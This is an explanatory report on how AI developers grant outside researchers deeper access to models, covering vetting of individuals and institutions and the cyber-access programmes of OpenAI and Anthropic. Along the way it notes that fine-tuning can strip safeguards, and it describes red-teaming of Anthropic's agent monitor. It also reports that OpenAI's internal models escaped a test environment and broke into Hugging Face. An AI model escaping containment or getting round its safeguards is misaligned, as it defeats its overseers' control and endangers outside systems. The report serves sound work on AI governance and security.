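# Research access to AI models: should trust attach to individuals, institutions or projects?

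## What research access is, and the three things trust can attach to

Research access is access to an AI model beyond what ordinary users get, which the model's developer gives to people outside the company so that they can study or test it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers, and the public sends text to them through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests automatically. Users see little besides the answers. A researcher who wants to know whether the model could help an attacker, or why its safeguards fail, often needs to see or change more than that. The same access would be useful to a thief or a saboteur, so developers grant it selectively. In deciding who gets it, they can rely on a person they have checked by name, on an institution that answers for its staff, or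 on a project they have approved for a stated purpose.

### Why ordinary use is not enough

Commercial models decline some requests because developers train them to, and many developers add classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block what looks harmful. If a model declines a researcher's request to help break into a computer network, the researcher learns very little, because the model may lack the skill or the safeguards may be hiding it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that caps on the number of requests can keep a tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

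For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers about how limited access affected their work. Some had dropped lines of research. One wanted to study how models keep track of which value belongs to which variable, but the best freely downloadable models could not do this reliably, and the researcher lacked sufficient access to the models that could. Others could describe a behaviour but not explain it, because the company had published too little about how it trained the model. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* calls the difference between what a company's staff can use and what outside safety researchers can use the "model access gap", and warns that it may widen.

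Testing by question and answer also has a limit that a larger request quota can't remove. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are too many possible inputs to search, so testers have to guess where the failures are. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. A tester who can only ask questions can collect cases in which the model did not pander, but can never be sure of the next case. A tester who can read the model's internal state can check whether it contains any trace of the user's political views. Finding none would be much stronger evidence that the model does not pander to them.

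*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the simpler method. It argues that question-and-answer access is the minimum for an informative audit, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and produces results that match how the system would behave in practice. Neither position holds that one depth of access suits every study. Bucknall and Trager found that much evaluation work needed only the ability to query a model repeatedly, while interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, needed nearly full access. A developer who knows only who is asking therefore cannot tell how much access to give.

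### The depths of access

From the least dangerous to the most, the depths run roughly as follows.

1. Ordinary use. The researcher sends requests through the public product with all its safeguards on.
2. Reduced refusals. The developer turns on a setting in which the model declines fewer sensitive requests for approved users, or turns off some of the classifiers. At the far end is a "helpful-only" model, a version without harmlessness training. A malicious tester who wanted help with a cyberattack could simply ask for it.
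3. Fine-tuning. The researcher trains the model further on examples of their own choosing. This can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden. It can also strip the safeguards: Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid them almost entirely.
4. A view of internal activations or reasoning. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from question to answer, and reasoning here means the working that many models write out before they reply. Researchers look in both for signs of dangerous or deceptive behaviour. An outsider who sees enough of the numbers can start to reconstruct the model's size and design.
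5. Unreleased models. Outsiders test a version before the public gets it, while a bad result can still change the decision to release. Nobody yet knows quite what such a model can do.
6. Weights. These are the learned numbers that make up the model itself. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it, retrain it and pass it on.

Meta's experience with its LLaMA model shows why weights come last. In February 2023, the company sent the model to approved outside researchers, and all of it, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Meta had chosen the recipients but kept no control over the copies.

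The order is only a rule of thumb. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, rated each kind of access against dangers such as theft, tampering and misuse. They rated changing a model's internals as the most dangerous and counted fine-tuning as a form of it, which would put fine-tuning above viewing activations. Querying a model was among the lowest overall, but still rated "high" for the danger that the tester finds a way round the safeguards. Access to an unreleased model can be combined with any of the other depths. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, basing them on three workshops and consultation with 39 experts in a project that Google supported. Companies disclose few incidents, so outsiders cannot check the ratings against a record of actual breaches.

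### Why schemes have tiers, and what the trust is for

An access tier is one level in a scheme where each higher level opens more of the model or removes more safeguards. Under the "differentiated access" that Bucknall and Trager proposed for researchers, many people get shallow access, a smaller number whom the developer has come to trust get the sensitive kinds, and nobody gets more than the proposed research requires. A single low level would shut out the studies that need the most access, while a single high level would require the developer to check every applicant as though they were about to receive the weights. Checking takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues list the strain on developers' staff as one of the two main obstacles to wider access, along with security.

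Before granting a tier of access, a developer vets the applicant by checking such things as identity, employer, record, security and purpose. Vetting is partly an attempt to predict how the applicant will behave. The developer hopes that a person with a traceable name and a career to lose is less likely to publish a working method of attack. Vetting also settles liability, because someone signs the confidentiality agreement and the developer then knows whom to pursue if a transcript leaks.

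Finally, a developer can withdraw trust. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared access to a hosted model with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The company can watch how people use the model, block those who break the rules, and remove abilities that turn out to be harmful. It can do none of this once someone has copied the model's weights, so a developer that shares them has only its forecast and its contracts to rely on. Those contracts may offer limited protection. Casper and colleagues thought it unclear whether companies could enforce protective rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on employees without the backing of outside law.

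Engineering can reduce how much trust a scheme needs. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. Casper and colleagues describe secure rooms at the developer's offices, and interfaces that let an auditor run any process on a model without copying its weights. These measures protect against theft, but they do much less to stop someone from getting a harmful answer out of a model with reduced refusals and leaving with it.

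### Three units and four questions

A unit of trust is what a scheme vets, grants access to and holds to account. It may be a person, a sponsoring institution or a project. A sponsoring institution is a university, company, nonprofit or public body that applies for its staff and answers for what they do. A project is a described piece of work with named people, methods and an end date.

Arguments over which unit is best tend to mix up four questions. Whom or what does the developer check? Who holds the grant, meaning the permission with its end date and conditions? What does the grant cover? Who answers for a breach, including misuse, leaks, shared credentials and work beyond the approved scope? A single scheme can use different units for different questions.

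Three invented applicants make this concrete. All of them ask a developer for a model with reduced refusals, in order to study how its safeguards fail. They need it because the safeguards reach an ordinary user as one lump: a blocked request does not reveal whether the model's training or a separate classifier did the blocking. One applicant is a postdoc in a university lab. Another works for a small evaluation organisation, which tests AI models for developers and governments. The last is an independent researcher, with no institution able or willing to sponsor the application. A plausible scheme might treat them like this:

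| Question | Postdoc | Employee of the evaluation organisation | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what does the developer check? | The postdoc, by name | The organisation's security and staff controls | The researcher, by name |
| Who holds the grant? | The university | The organisation | The researcher |
| What does it cover? | One study of safeguards | Any evaluation the organisation takes on | One study of safeguards |
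| Who answers for a breach? | The university | The organisation, as far as its money goes | The researcher alone |

The postdoc's column mixes all three units, because the developer checks a person, an institution holds the permission and the liability, and a project sets the limits. Projects appear only in the row on coverage because a developer can examine a project in advance, but a project cannot sign a contract or pay damages. A scheme that "trusts projects" therefore still needs a person or an institution behind each one. Trusting an institution leaves a different gap, since the university can sign but the postdoc types the prompts. The independent researcher's column has no second party, so if the check on that one person was wrong, nothing else in the scheme makes up for it.

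The table also shows how two people can seem to disagree about a scheme when both are right. Someone who favours verifying individuals may be thinking only of the top row, while someone who objects that individuals cannot pay for the harm they cause is talking about the bottom row.

### Where the question came from

Shevlane's chapter responded to a debate among AI developers about publication, in which the usual options were to release a model's files or keep them secret. He pointed out that a model is a tool as well as a piece of information, and that a company can let people use the tool without giving them the information. His early example was GPT-3, for which OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned, and those it judged case by case, so approval depended on the purpose. For research, he imagined deeper access for "approved, trustworthy researchers"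 who would promise not to share anything useful for copying the model. This access would depend on the person, but he did not specify the criteria. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, similarly suggested special logins for researchers and a neutral third party that could take over decisions about which applications to permit.

Bucknall and Trager wanted the deeper features to go to "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects", with a board independent of the company's own research weighing each project's benefits and drawbacks. They also suggested that applicants might have to show adequate information security, which a university or company can do far more easily than someone working alone. Their proposal involves individuals, institutions and projects, though it does not separate the three.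 They acknowledge that hard questions remain about the criteria for each tier, what counts as research, and how to decide fairly.

Casper and colleagues focused on auditors rather than researchers, and drew their examples from regulated professions. In the United States, financial auditors register with an oversight board and follow its standards, and the law restricts their conflicts of interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants. In both cases an outside body vouches for the individual auditor or inspector. AI had no such body in 2024.

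### Who should qualify, according to recent proposals

Since then the literature has become much more precise about what access evaluators should get than about who should get it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits signatories to giving outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues turned this into three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can query a model, including helpful-only versions, and get basic information about it. The middle level adds fine-tuning and a partial view of the internals, and the highest adds full access to activations and the freedom to design one's own training objective. The level depends on the model being tested. A minor update might need only the lowest, a significant jump in capability the middle one, and a step change the highest.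 Charnock and colleagues don't distinguish between evaluators, except to suggest that companies could reserve the most hazardous reports for those with strong security. A developer could use the levels to help decide what access to offer the three applicants, but would still have to decide which of them should get it.

Hurel and colleagues come closer to an answer in their list of security controls. They recommend security screening of personnel, an assessment of the evaluator's "security posture" before access begins, expiring credentials, and access limited to the current evaluation. In effect, these controls check the person, check the institution and limit access by project. Hurel and colleagues do not say which should matter most, or what to do with an applicant who can satisfy only two.

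The deepest access so far has gone to a few established organisations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more such assessments. The paper mentions personnel vetting and contractual cooling-off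 periods for evaluators, and says teams should "collectively have the expertise" they need, which is a requirement on an organisation more than on any member of it.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers still decide whether outsiders get access, and that this access often stops at querying. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares having developers set access tiers, which is fast but lacks independent verification, with having regulators set them, which is authoritative but slow and coarse. It recommends an independent evaluation body instead, though this remains a proposal.

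METR and Redwood do AI safety research in the plain sense, in that they try to find out whether the models, or the company's control over them, are dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American government AI institutes access for this kind of research, so that they could look for weaknesses in the companies' classifiers. Of the three applicants, only the employee of the evaluation organisation resembles the people who have received access in this way. The two companies' cybersecurity programmes of 2026 serve security practitioners, who mostly want to use a capable model to find and fix flaws in other software. OpenAI has a route for individuals, and Anthropic sets requirements for organisations. Most of the detailed public rules on vetting come from these programmes. They are useful evidence of how a developer checks people and organisations, but a rule that works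 for a company's security team may not suit a postdoc who wants to publish how the model's own safeguards failed.

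## Vetting the individual researcher

When trust attaches to individuals, one named person passes the checks, holds the grant and answers for any breach. OpenAI has offered this kind of access to security practitioners since February 2026, and archives of restricted research data have vetted researchers individually for much longer. Both show how much a developer can learn about an unfamiliar applicant from a document, a form and a login.

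### The steps of a personal check

Vetting usually begins with the applicant photographing a passport or driving licence, which the developer or a contractor then checks is genuine. Some schemes add a live check, in which software compares the applicant's face on camera with the photograph on the document, because otherwise someone could apply with a stolen scan. If the applicant passes, the developer learns that a real person with this name is applying, but nothing about that person's work.

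Once the developer has a researcher's name, it can search sanctions lists and its own list of banned users. Banks do something similar under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, and AI companies have borrowed the term. A background check also covers criminal records and past employment. Both checks find only what is already on record, so someone planning a first offence would pass.

Assessing an applicant's skill and track record takes more judgement. An applicant can point to publications, software, references, or flaws they have found and reported responsibly. Skill matters because an unskilled researcher can cause harm by accident, for example by running attack code outside a sealed test environment. Training addresses some of the same risks. For research access, it might cover how to store transcripts and whom to tell if the model produces something dangerous.

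Archives of restricted data have seldom looked closely at the individual applicant. In *Researcher Credentialing for Administrative Data*, Tyler, Davidson Bleckman and Levenstein (2018) reviewed the practices of 23 archives, 16 of them in the United States. Eighteen asked for the applicant's name and eighteen for an institutional affiliation, but only three asked for a CV, and no more than four required any one kind of training. More asked for documents about the project, with fifteen wanting a statement of purpose and thirteen a signed data use agreement. Many of these archives seem to have relied on employers to know the applicants.

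The applicant then makes a personal agreement to stay within the approved use and report problems. The developer may also ask for an attestation, which is a signed statement of fact, for example that the applicant has permission to test a particular system. If the attestation is false, the developer has a clear reason to end the access.

These checks apply to a person, but the model receives requests from an account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing, which ties a real person to the account at the start, from a hardware key, which protects the account at every later login. The key is a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone and holds a secret that never leaves the device. A thief can reuse a password that someone types into a fake website, but the site gets nothing reusable from the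 key.

People change jobs, fall out with colleagues and lose their devices, so a careful scheme repeats some checks when a grant comes up for renewal and can switch off access in between.

### OpenAI's route to Daybreak Blue

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now has two tiers, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which gives reduced refusals on several general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Astra, OpenAI's flagship, keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and takes them through these steps:

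1. Sign in to an account with an eligible paid plan.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security and register at least two ways of signing in, one of them a physical key. Passwords and codes sent by email or text message then stop working.
3. Save recovery keys and sign in again.
4. Verify identity.
5. Choose the hardware key to use for Daybreak.
6. Check the result. Completing the other steps does not guarantee approval.

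OpenAI starts the identity check only after applicants have a subscription and have secured their accounts, so they pay for the subscription, and perhaps a security key, before they learn whether the company will accept them.

OpenAI requires the key to have current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for signing in without passwords. The key's secret must be impossible to copy or sync, and the key must send signed information about its model so that OpenAI can tell what kind of device it is. A passkey (a cryptographic credential that replaces a password) does not qualify if it is stored on a phone or in a password manager.

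Persona, an identity-verification company, handles the identity check. It uses a government ID and, according to Biometric Update, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Passing Persona's check does not guarantee access. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher who reported working for a large company described being refused after passing it. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. A colleague on the same team got in after a few tries on different devices. This is one applicant's account, and the applicant suspected a bug. OpenAI now accepts another attempt when the verification page offers one, but support staff still cannot override a decision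 or give details of the checks behind it.

Approval changes less than an applicant might expect. Reduced refusals are off by default, and members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests involving advanced attack techniques with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, which removes the separate classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests. The model's own training still leads it to refuse nearly all of the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's light check on individuals makes more sense given how little extra access it grants.

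A member can lose access by turning off Advanced Account Security or removing their last qualifying key. To get back in, the member must fix the problem, repeat the identity check and go through review again, with no promise of approval. OpenAI has also cut off some Blue members because of a technical fault in its verification process.

### How the rules changed during 2026

OpenAI launched the programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its classifiers were sending suspicious requests to an older, less capable model. Some of those requests came from programmers doing ordinary work. Users could keep the newer model by verifying their identity on a web page, while companies applied for whole teams through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI wrote in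 its developer documentation, *Cyber Safety*, that it hoped very few people would need to join.

On 14 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding tiers. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less, which went first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

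OpenAI next turned to account security, releasing Advanced Account Security on 30 April. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) made it compulsory from 1 June for individual members who used the most permissive models. At that stage a software passkey was enough. A week later, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) repeated the rule and the alternative for organisations, which could instead attest that their staff used phishing-resistant sign-in.

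In August OpenAI extended the rule to every individual account in Daybreak and required hardware keys from 1 September, though it later gave existing members until 1 October to comply. Alongside the key rule, the company tightened its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions (FIDO Alliance, *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*). Keys are easier to get in some places than others. By September the manufacturer Yubico had extended its bundle for OpenAI users to ten more countries, including Egypt, Japan and Mexico (Jadhav, 2026, *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries*).

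Most of these additions protect the account. Over the same months, OpenAI announced no training course for individuals and no requirement for references. It may have judged that the wrong person was most likely to get access by stealing a vetted account, or that security keys are easier to check at scale than people's careers. OpenAI accepted an organisation's word that its logins were secure, but it required individuals to present a device whose model it could verify.

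### OpenAI's case for checking identity

OpenAI argues that a request does not reveal its purpose, so the developer has to look at who sent it. Someone who asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code may own the code and want to repair it, or may be planning a break-in. In February OpenAI used this example to explain why safeguards had got in the way of honest security work.

In April OpenAI proposed choosing the senders by clear and objective criteria, such as identity verification, which it wanted to automate over time. It thought that deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" was neither practical nor appropriate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, who told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic, which was then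 giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. A volunteer who maintains widely used software has little chance of appearing on a list of 40, even though an attacker might be very interested in that software.

This is a good argument against a short list, but OpenAI's own criteria have become less objective than it suggests. OpenAI now weighs the intended use, "risk considerations" and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. A passport cannot establish the last of these, and judging it means picking winners to some degree. Because OpenAI does not explain refusals, rejected applicants cannot tell whether their documents or OpenAI's judgement led to the decision.

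The argument is also weaker for research access. Almost anyone who runs a computer system has a claim to defend it, but far fewer people have a claim to study how a developer's safeguards fail. The benefit of letting them do so depends on whether they can do the study well, which an identity check does not test. OpenAI itself does not apply the argument to biological research, where it offers trusted access only to eligible researchers at approved organisations.

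### Credentials that travel with the researcher

If each developer runs its own checks, a researcher who studies four companies' models must be vetted four times. Archives of sensitive data faced this problem earlier, and several groups proposed a portable credential, a vetted status that researchers keep when they change employers or projects.

The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a large data archive at the University of Michigan, proposed a "Researcher Passport" in a 2018 white paper by Margaret Levenstein, Allison Tyler and Johanna Davidson Bleckman. The paper appeared soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British firm improperly obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users. The university's Institute for Social Research noted in *Report details progress on new researcher credentialing system* (2018) that many people had wondered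 how anyone could misuse data that established researchers had accessed.

Under this design, an issuing organisation verifies the researcher's identity, qualifications, experience and training, and issues a passport. The passport shows the highest of four levels of data sensitivity at which the holder can expect a streamlined review. The archive that holds the data then examines each request and, if it agrees, issues a visa for that dataset and a method of access. The visas form a record of what the person has used before. The University Record, the university's newspaper, described researchers gaining more access as trust grew. Tyler and colleagues worked through the examples of a professor and a *New York Times* reporter, so a passport holder did not need a university post.

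The passport attaches the identity check to the person, but the project still needs approval. However, Tyler and colleagues found that archives were unwilling to rely on other institutions' identity checks, and traced this partly to terminology. "Restricted", for instance, was the most common label for both moderately and highly sensitive data, so an archive can't tell which level someone's clearance for restricted data elsewhere covers.

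ICPSR planned a pilot for the autumn of 2018. Its later account, *From Plan to Reality*, gives no results from the pilot. In early 2024, Researcher Passport replaced the archive's old login system, but ICPSR kept users of restricted data, for whom the idea was conceived, on the old system "for now". A 2023 presentation, *Researcher Passport*, had described sharing verified credentials with reviewers as a future step. According to ICPSR's *What is Researcher Passport?*, it is the archive's system for registration and login, and people can instead sign in with LinkedIn, Google or the researcher-identifier service ORCID. ICPSR adopted the account, but the published record does not show that other archives came to accept its vetting.

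Genomics has gone further in vetting researchers individually. *Registered access* (Dyke et al., 2018) proposed a tier between data that anyone can download and data that a committee releases case by case. Users would verify their identity, attest that they belong to an accepted category, such as researchers or clinicians, and agree to basic terms, without having to defend each project. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* (Cabili et al., 2018) suggested that researchers apply once to show that they are qualified, then use the same card for every participating dataset with a compatible policy.

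The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), the standards body behind registered access, turned much of this into technical specifications. It delivered version 1.0 of its own passport in October 2019, according to *A report on GA4GH researcher ID*. A researcher can present several visas at once to access several datasets, as GA4GH's *Researcher Identities* explains. The standard includes visas for a person's status as a genuine researcher and for the terms they have accepted, the two things registered access depends on. DUOS, a system for handling data requests developed by the Broad Institute, still uses library cards. An official at the researcher's institution issues the card, so a researcher who leaves may lose it.

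AI companies could copy the GA4GH arrangement, with each company deciding which visas it accepts. For now, one company may disregard another's approval. The applicant on OpenAI's forum had already been through Anthropic's verification programme "without issue".

A shared credential would also create a new risk. Mhaidli, Cundiff and colleagues (2022) assessed the ICPSR passport in *Privacy Impact Assessments for Digital Repositories* because a central system has to collect, store and pass on a lot of personal information about researchers. An attacker who obtained a central register of everyone cleared to use AI models with reduced refusals would know whose accounts to steal.

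### What a personal check misses

The most serious objection is that verifying someone's identity does not establish their intent. An attacker with a clean passport can pass the check, and so can an honest researcher who later decides to cause harm. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist who already had authorised access to the bacterium. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identification and use-case requirements will not prevent all misuse, and relies on its other safeguards to reduce the rest. In May it had tied wider access to greater confidence not only about who is using the model but also about which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

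A check made at entry also goes out of date, because the researcher may later take on debts, change employers or develop a grudge. OpenAI repeats the identity check when a member loses access over account security, but it has published no schedule for rechecking individuals who keep their security settings in order. Monitoring partly makes up for this. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to its most cyber-capable models while it reviews API requests that look suspicious. But much of the behaviour it would have to judge looks the same whether it comes from attackers or defenders.

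Someone other than the member can also end up using an account. Hardware keys protect well against phishing, and OpenAI shortens login sessions to give thieves less time to use a stolen one. But a key doesn't stop a member from lending it to a friend or pasting a friend's questions into the model. Malware on the member's laptop can wait until they log in and then read the model's responses.

That laptop is a weak point in any scheme of this kind. Device signals at sign-up reveal far less than an inspection of how someone stores files or who else uses the machine. For GPT-6 Cyber, a more dangerous model open only to organisations, OpenAI verifies the customer's security setup and accepts API requests only from listed network addresses. The individual checklist has no equivalent. OpenAI recommends that members run security work in isolated environments, but nobody checks whether someone working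 at home does so.

Vetting individuals still has two advantages. First, the threat of a public ban deters misuse, especially in security research, where careers depend on being trusted with knowledge of flaws in other people's systems. Second, identity checks make bans harder to evade, since a banned user can't just open another account with a new email address. The deterrent works only if the developer is likely to notice the misuse, and it is weaker for a student who has no career to lose yet.

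The other advantage is that nobody is excluded for lack of an employer. OpenAI's route does exclude people for other reasons, including age, region, the cost of a paid plan, and the lack of a suitable key, but most of these barriers are easier to overcome than the need to find a university willing to sign.

### The three applicants

Suppose the developer in the earlier example followed OpenAI's approach and used only personal vetting to decide who could study its safeguards with reduced refusals. The developer would be applying OpenAI's vetting procedure to a purpose outside the Daybreak programme, because the uses OpenAI lists for Daybreak concern software and network security and do not include studying the model's own safeguards.

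The postdoc would pass easily, with a valid passport and a few publications, but the account could be a problem. OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on enterprise-managed accounts, or on accounts tied to a domain that an organisation has verified and claimed. If the university's accounts are set up this way, the postdoc has to apply with a personal one. The university then can't see what the postdoc does with the model, and might not know about the access at all. But the study can continue if the postdoc moves to another lab halfway through.

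Personal vetting is a poor fit for the employee of the evaluation organisation. The work needs a team, so each member must pass separately, and one unexplained refusal could hold up the whole evaluation. An employee who leaves keeps their access, and the organisation cannot cancel it. The developer never considers the organisation's strongest qualifications, such as secure machines and rules on who may read transcripts.

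Independent researchers gain most from individual vetting. Under OpenAI's individual route, having no sponsor doesn't count against them, and they could complete every step in the list above from home. A developer that wanted more assurance could ask for a record of flaws found and responsibly reported, which doesn't require an employer either. It still wouldn't know whether the researcher's laptop was secure. That may be acceptable if the setting opens about as little as Blue does. But studying how safeguards fail could well require a version that complies with most harmful requests, and a single stolen transcript from it might contain a working method of attack.

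## Relying on an institution to answer for its staff

A developer cannot easily inspect a researcher's laptop, but the researcher's employer often owns it. The employer also knows who has resigned, who has begun to behave oddly and which systems its staff may test. A developer can use that knowledge by checking the institution and delegating the checks on staff to it. Anthropic does this for the higher tiers of its cybersecurity programme. The US government has done it for years with human genetic data, and auditors have examined how far the government can rely on the assurances it receives.

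### How delegation works

1. The developer checks that the institution exists and does the kind of work it describes.
2. The institution chooses who will use the model and makes any checks on them that the developer requires.
3. The institution attests to its security, for example that its staff use only company laptops.
4. An administrator there gives each person a seat, which is an account with the extra access, and removes it when the person leaves.
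5. The institution watches how its people use the model and reports problems to the developer.

The developer carries out only the first step. It relies on a signed statement for the rest and may never learn most of the users' names. This saves a lot of work, since one review can cover a whole team, and it leaves the other checks to people better placed to make them, but the developer has trouble seeing whether those checks are done.

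### Anthropic's requirements for organisations

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets approved security professionals use the company's Claude models for security work with fewer blocks. Like OpenAI's Daybreak, it serves security practitioners rather than AI safety researchers, and it loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards. Individuals can apply for the lowest of its three tiers, Defense Access. Only organisations can apply for the other two: Red Team Access, which covers authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses, and Specialized Access, which covers the same work on systems such as power grids.

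Companies, nonprofits, universities and government teams go through business verification, which requires a legal name, address and registration number. One owner or administrator of the organisation's account submits the application, along with their own details. Approval covers only that account, so a university with two accounts has to apply twice.

An organisation that wants Red Team Access must also attest to these controls:

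- Staff sign in with a method that resists phishing.
- The organisation replaces its API keys, the strings of characters that let software use the account, at least every seven days. A stolen key soon stops working.
- Staff use accounts on the company's own domain.
- They work on devices that the organisation controls.
- The organisation limits where its computers can send data, which makes it harder to leak a transcript or to let an attack reach an outside system.
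- It runs background checks on staff.

Anthropic's software can confirm a few things. For example, a Red Team workspace in the Claude Console, where customers manage API access, stays inactive until the administrator turns API keys off. But no Console setting can show whether a background check took place or whether a tester copied the results to a home computer, so Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for these.

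It asks for firmer evidence that the applicant is a real and competent security team, and what it accepts depends on the kind of team:

| Applicant for Red Team Access | Evidence about the organisation | Evidence about the testers' skill |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current security certificate, the cybersecurity section of the annual report, or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for 12 months; the team's name, leader and rough size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance | One of: professional certifications, public work, or an internal test report with sensitive details removed |
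| Testing firm | One of: a formal role in numbering newly found software flaws, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, credit for a recently catalogued flaw, or a testing accreditation | Nothing further |
| Smaller testing firm without any of those | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months | At least two testers with certifications in attack techniques |
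| Government team | The team's name, leader and rough size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance | The same choice as an in-house team |

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check without the applicant's help, such as an entry in a public registry. It usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. But most of this evidence concerns reputation and skill, and a firm with a strong record of finding flaws may still protect its own laptops poorly. An in-house team can offer a certificate from an independent security auditor, the closest thing on the list to an outside check on the attested controls, but it can offer its annual report instead.

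Once an organisation is approved, its administrator can add people up to the tier's seat limit without applying again. At the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the organisation's application, and each must meet the tier's security requirements. A bank with an approved testing team therefore can't give spare seats to its software developers. On the cheaper Team plan, which offers only Defense Access, approval gives every user access.

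Anthropic also limits what an organisation can do for outsiders. If a company hires an outside testing firm, that firm should apply for its own access. A firm that wants to use its access for customers needs separate approval for each service and must name a company officer who signs off. Usually, the firm's staff operate the model, and customers receive finished work without prompting Claude or seeing its raw answers. A firm that serves customers without approval can be removed.

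Anthropic also monitors for misuse itself. Members must normally let it retain their data for this purpose, and by default its staff review what automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention for certain models can use the programme internally without having their data retained, so their own supervision matters much more.

### Why Anthropic might refuse an organisation

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed five factors that could keep an organisation out. As expected, these included whether Anthropic could verify the organisation and which tier the organisation wanted. The other three have no real equivalent in the vetting of an individual.

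The first of these was the organisation's main business. Anthropic built the programme for defence, and organisations that mainly do other work might not qualify. A company that sells surveillance tools would presumably struggle to qualify, however carefully it vets its staff.

Anthropic also considered the legal environment, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give access. Passport checks and hardware keys would not protect against a government order to share a company's account, because even honest employees would have to comply.

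Finally, Anthropic considered whom the work serves, and was more cautious with organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on the capabilities or put them to other uses. It didn't ban work for the state, and it has a route for government testing teams.

By early December Anthropic had taken this list off the page. It may well still apply the same factors, but applicants can no longer see them there. A refused organisation may reapply after seven days, and Anthropic suggests doing so with stronger evidence. That advice helps a firm whose certificate had expired, but not one refused because of the country it works in.

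### Signing officials at NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, controls access to large collections of human genetic data. Participants gave the data for research, and someone with enough skill might be able to identify them from it. A scientist who wants the data applies together with their institution, and a "signing official" approves the request. This official can legally bind the institution and usually works in its research grants office. Anthropic, by comparison, takes the application from the account's owner or administrator, who in some companies may be an engineer.

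By approving a request, the signing official gives NIH several assurances:

- The institution has followed the relevant laws and its own policies.
- Other departments with a stake, such as information technology and those overseeing research on people, have reviewed the NIH policy and agree with its principles.
- The lead scientist is in good standing, with no known sanctions.
- The lead scientist is eligible to do independent research.

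NIH requires applicants to be permanent employees at about the level of a tenure-track professor, which excludes postdocs, students and trainees. This is partly because someone at that level has the authority to make their staff follow the terms. Postdocs can still use the data, but only under the applicant's direct supervision. The application also names a senior IT official, who should be able to make sure that everyone involved follows the security rules. A collaborator at another university must apply through that university, so one institution cannot vouch for another's staff.

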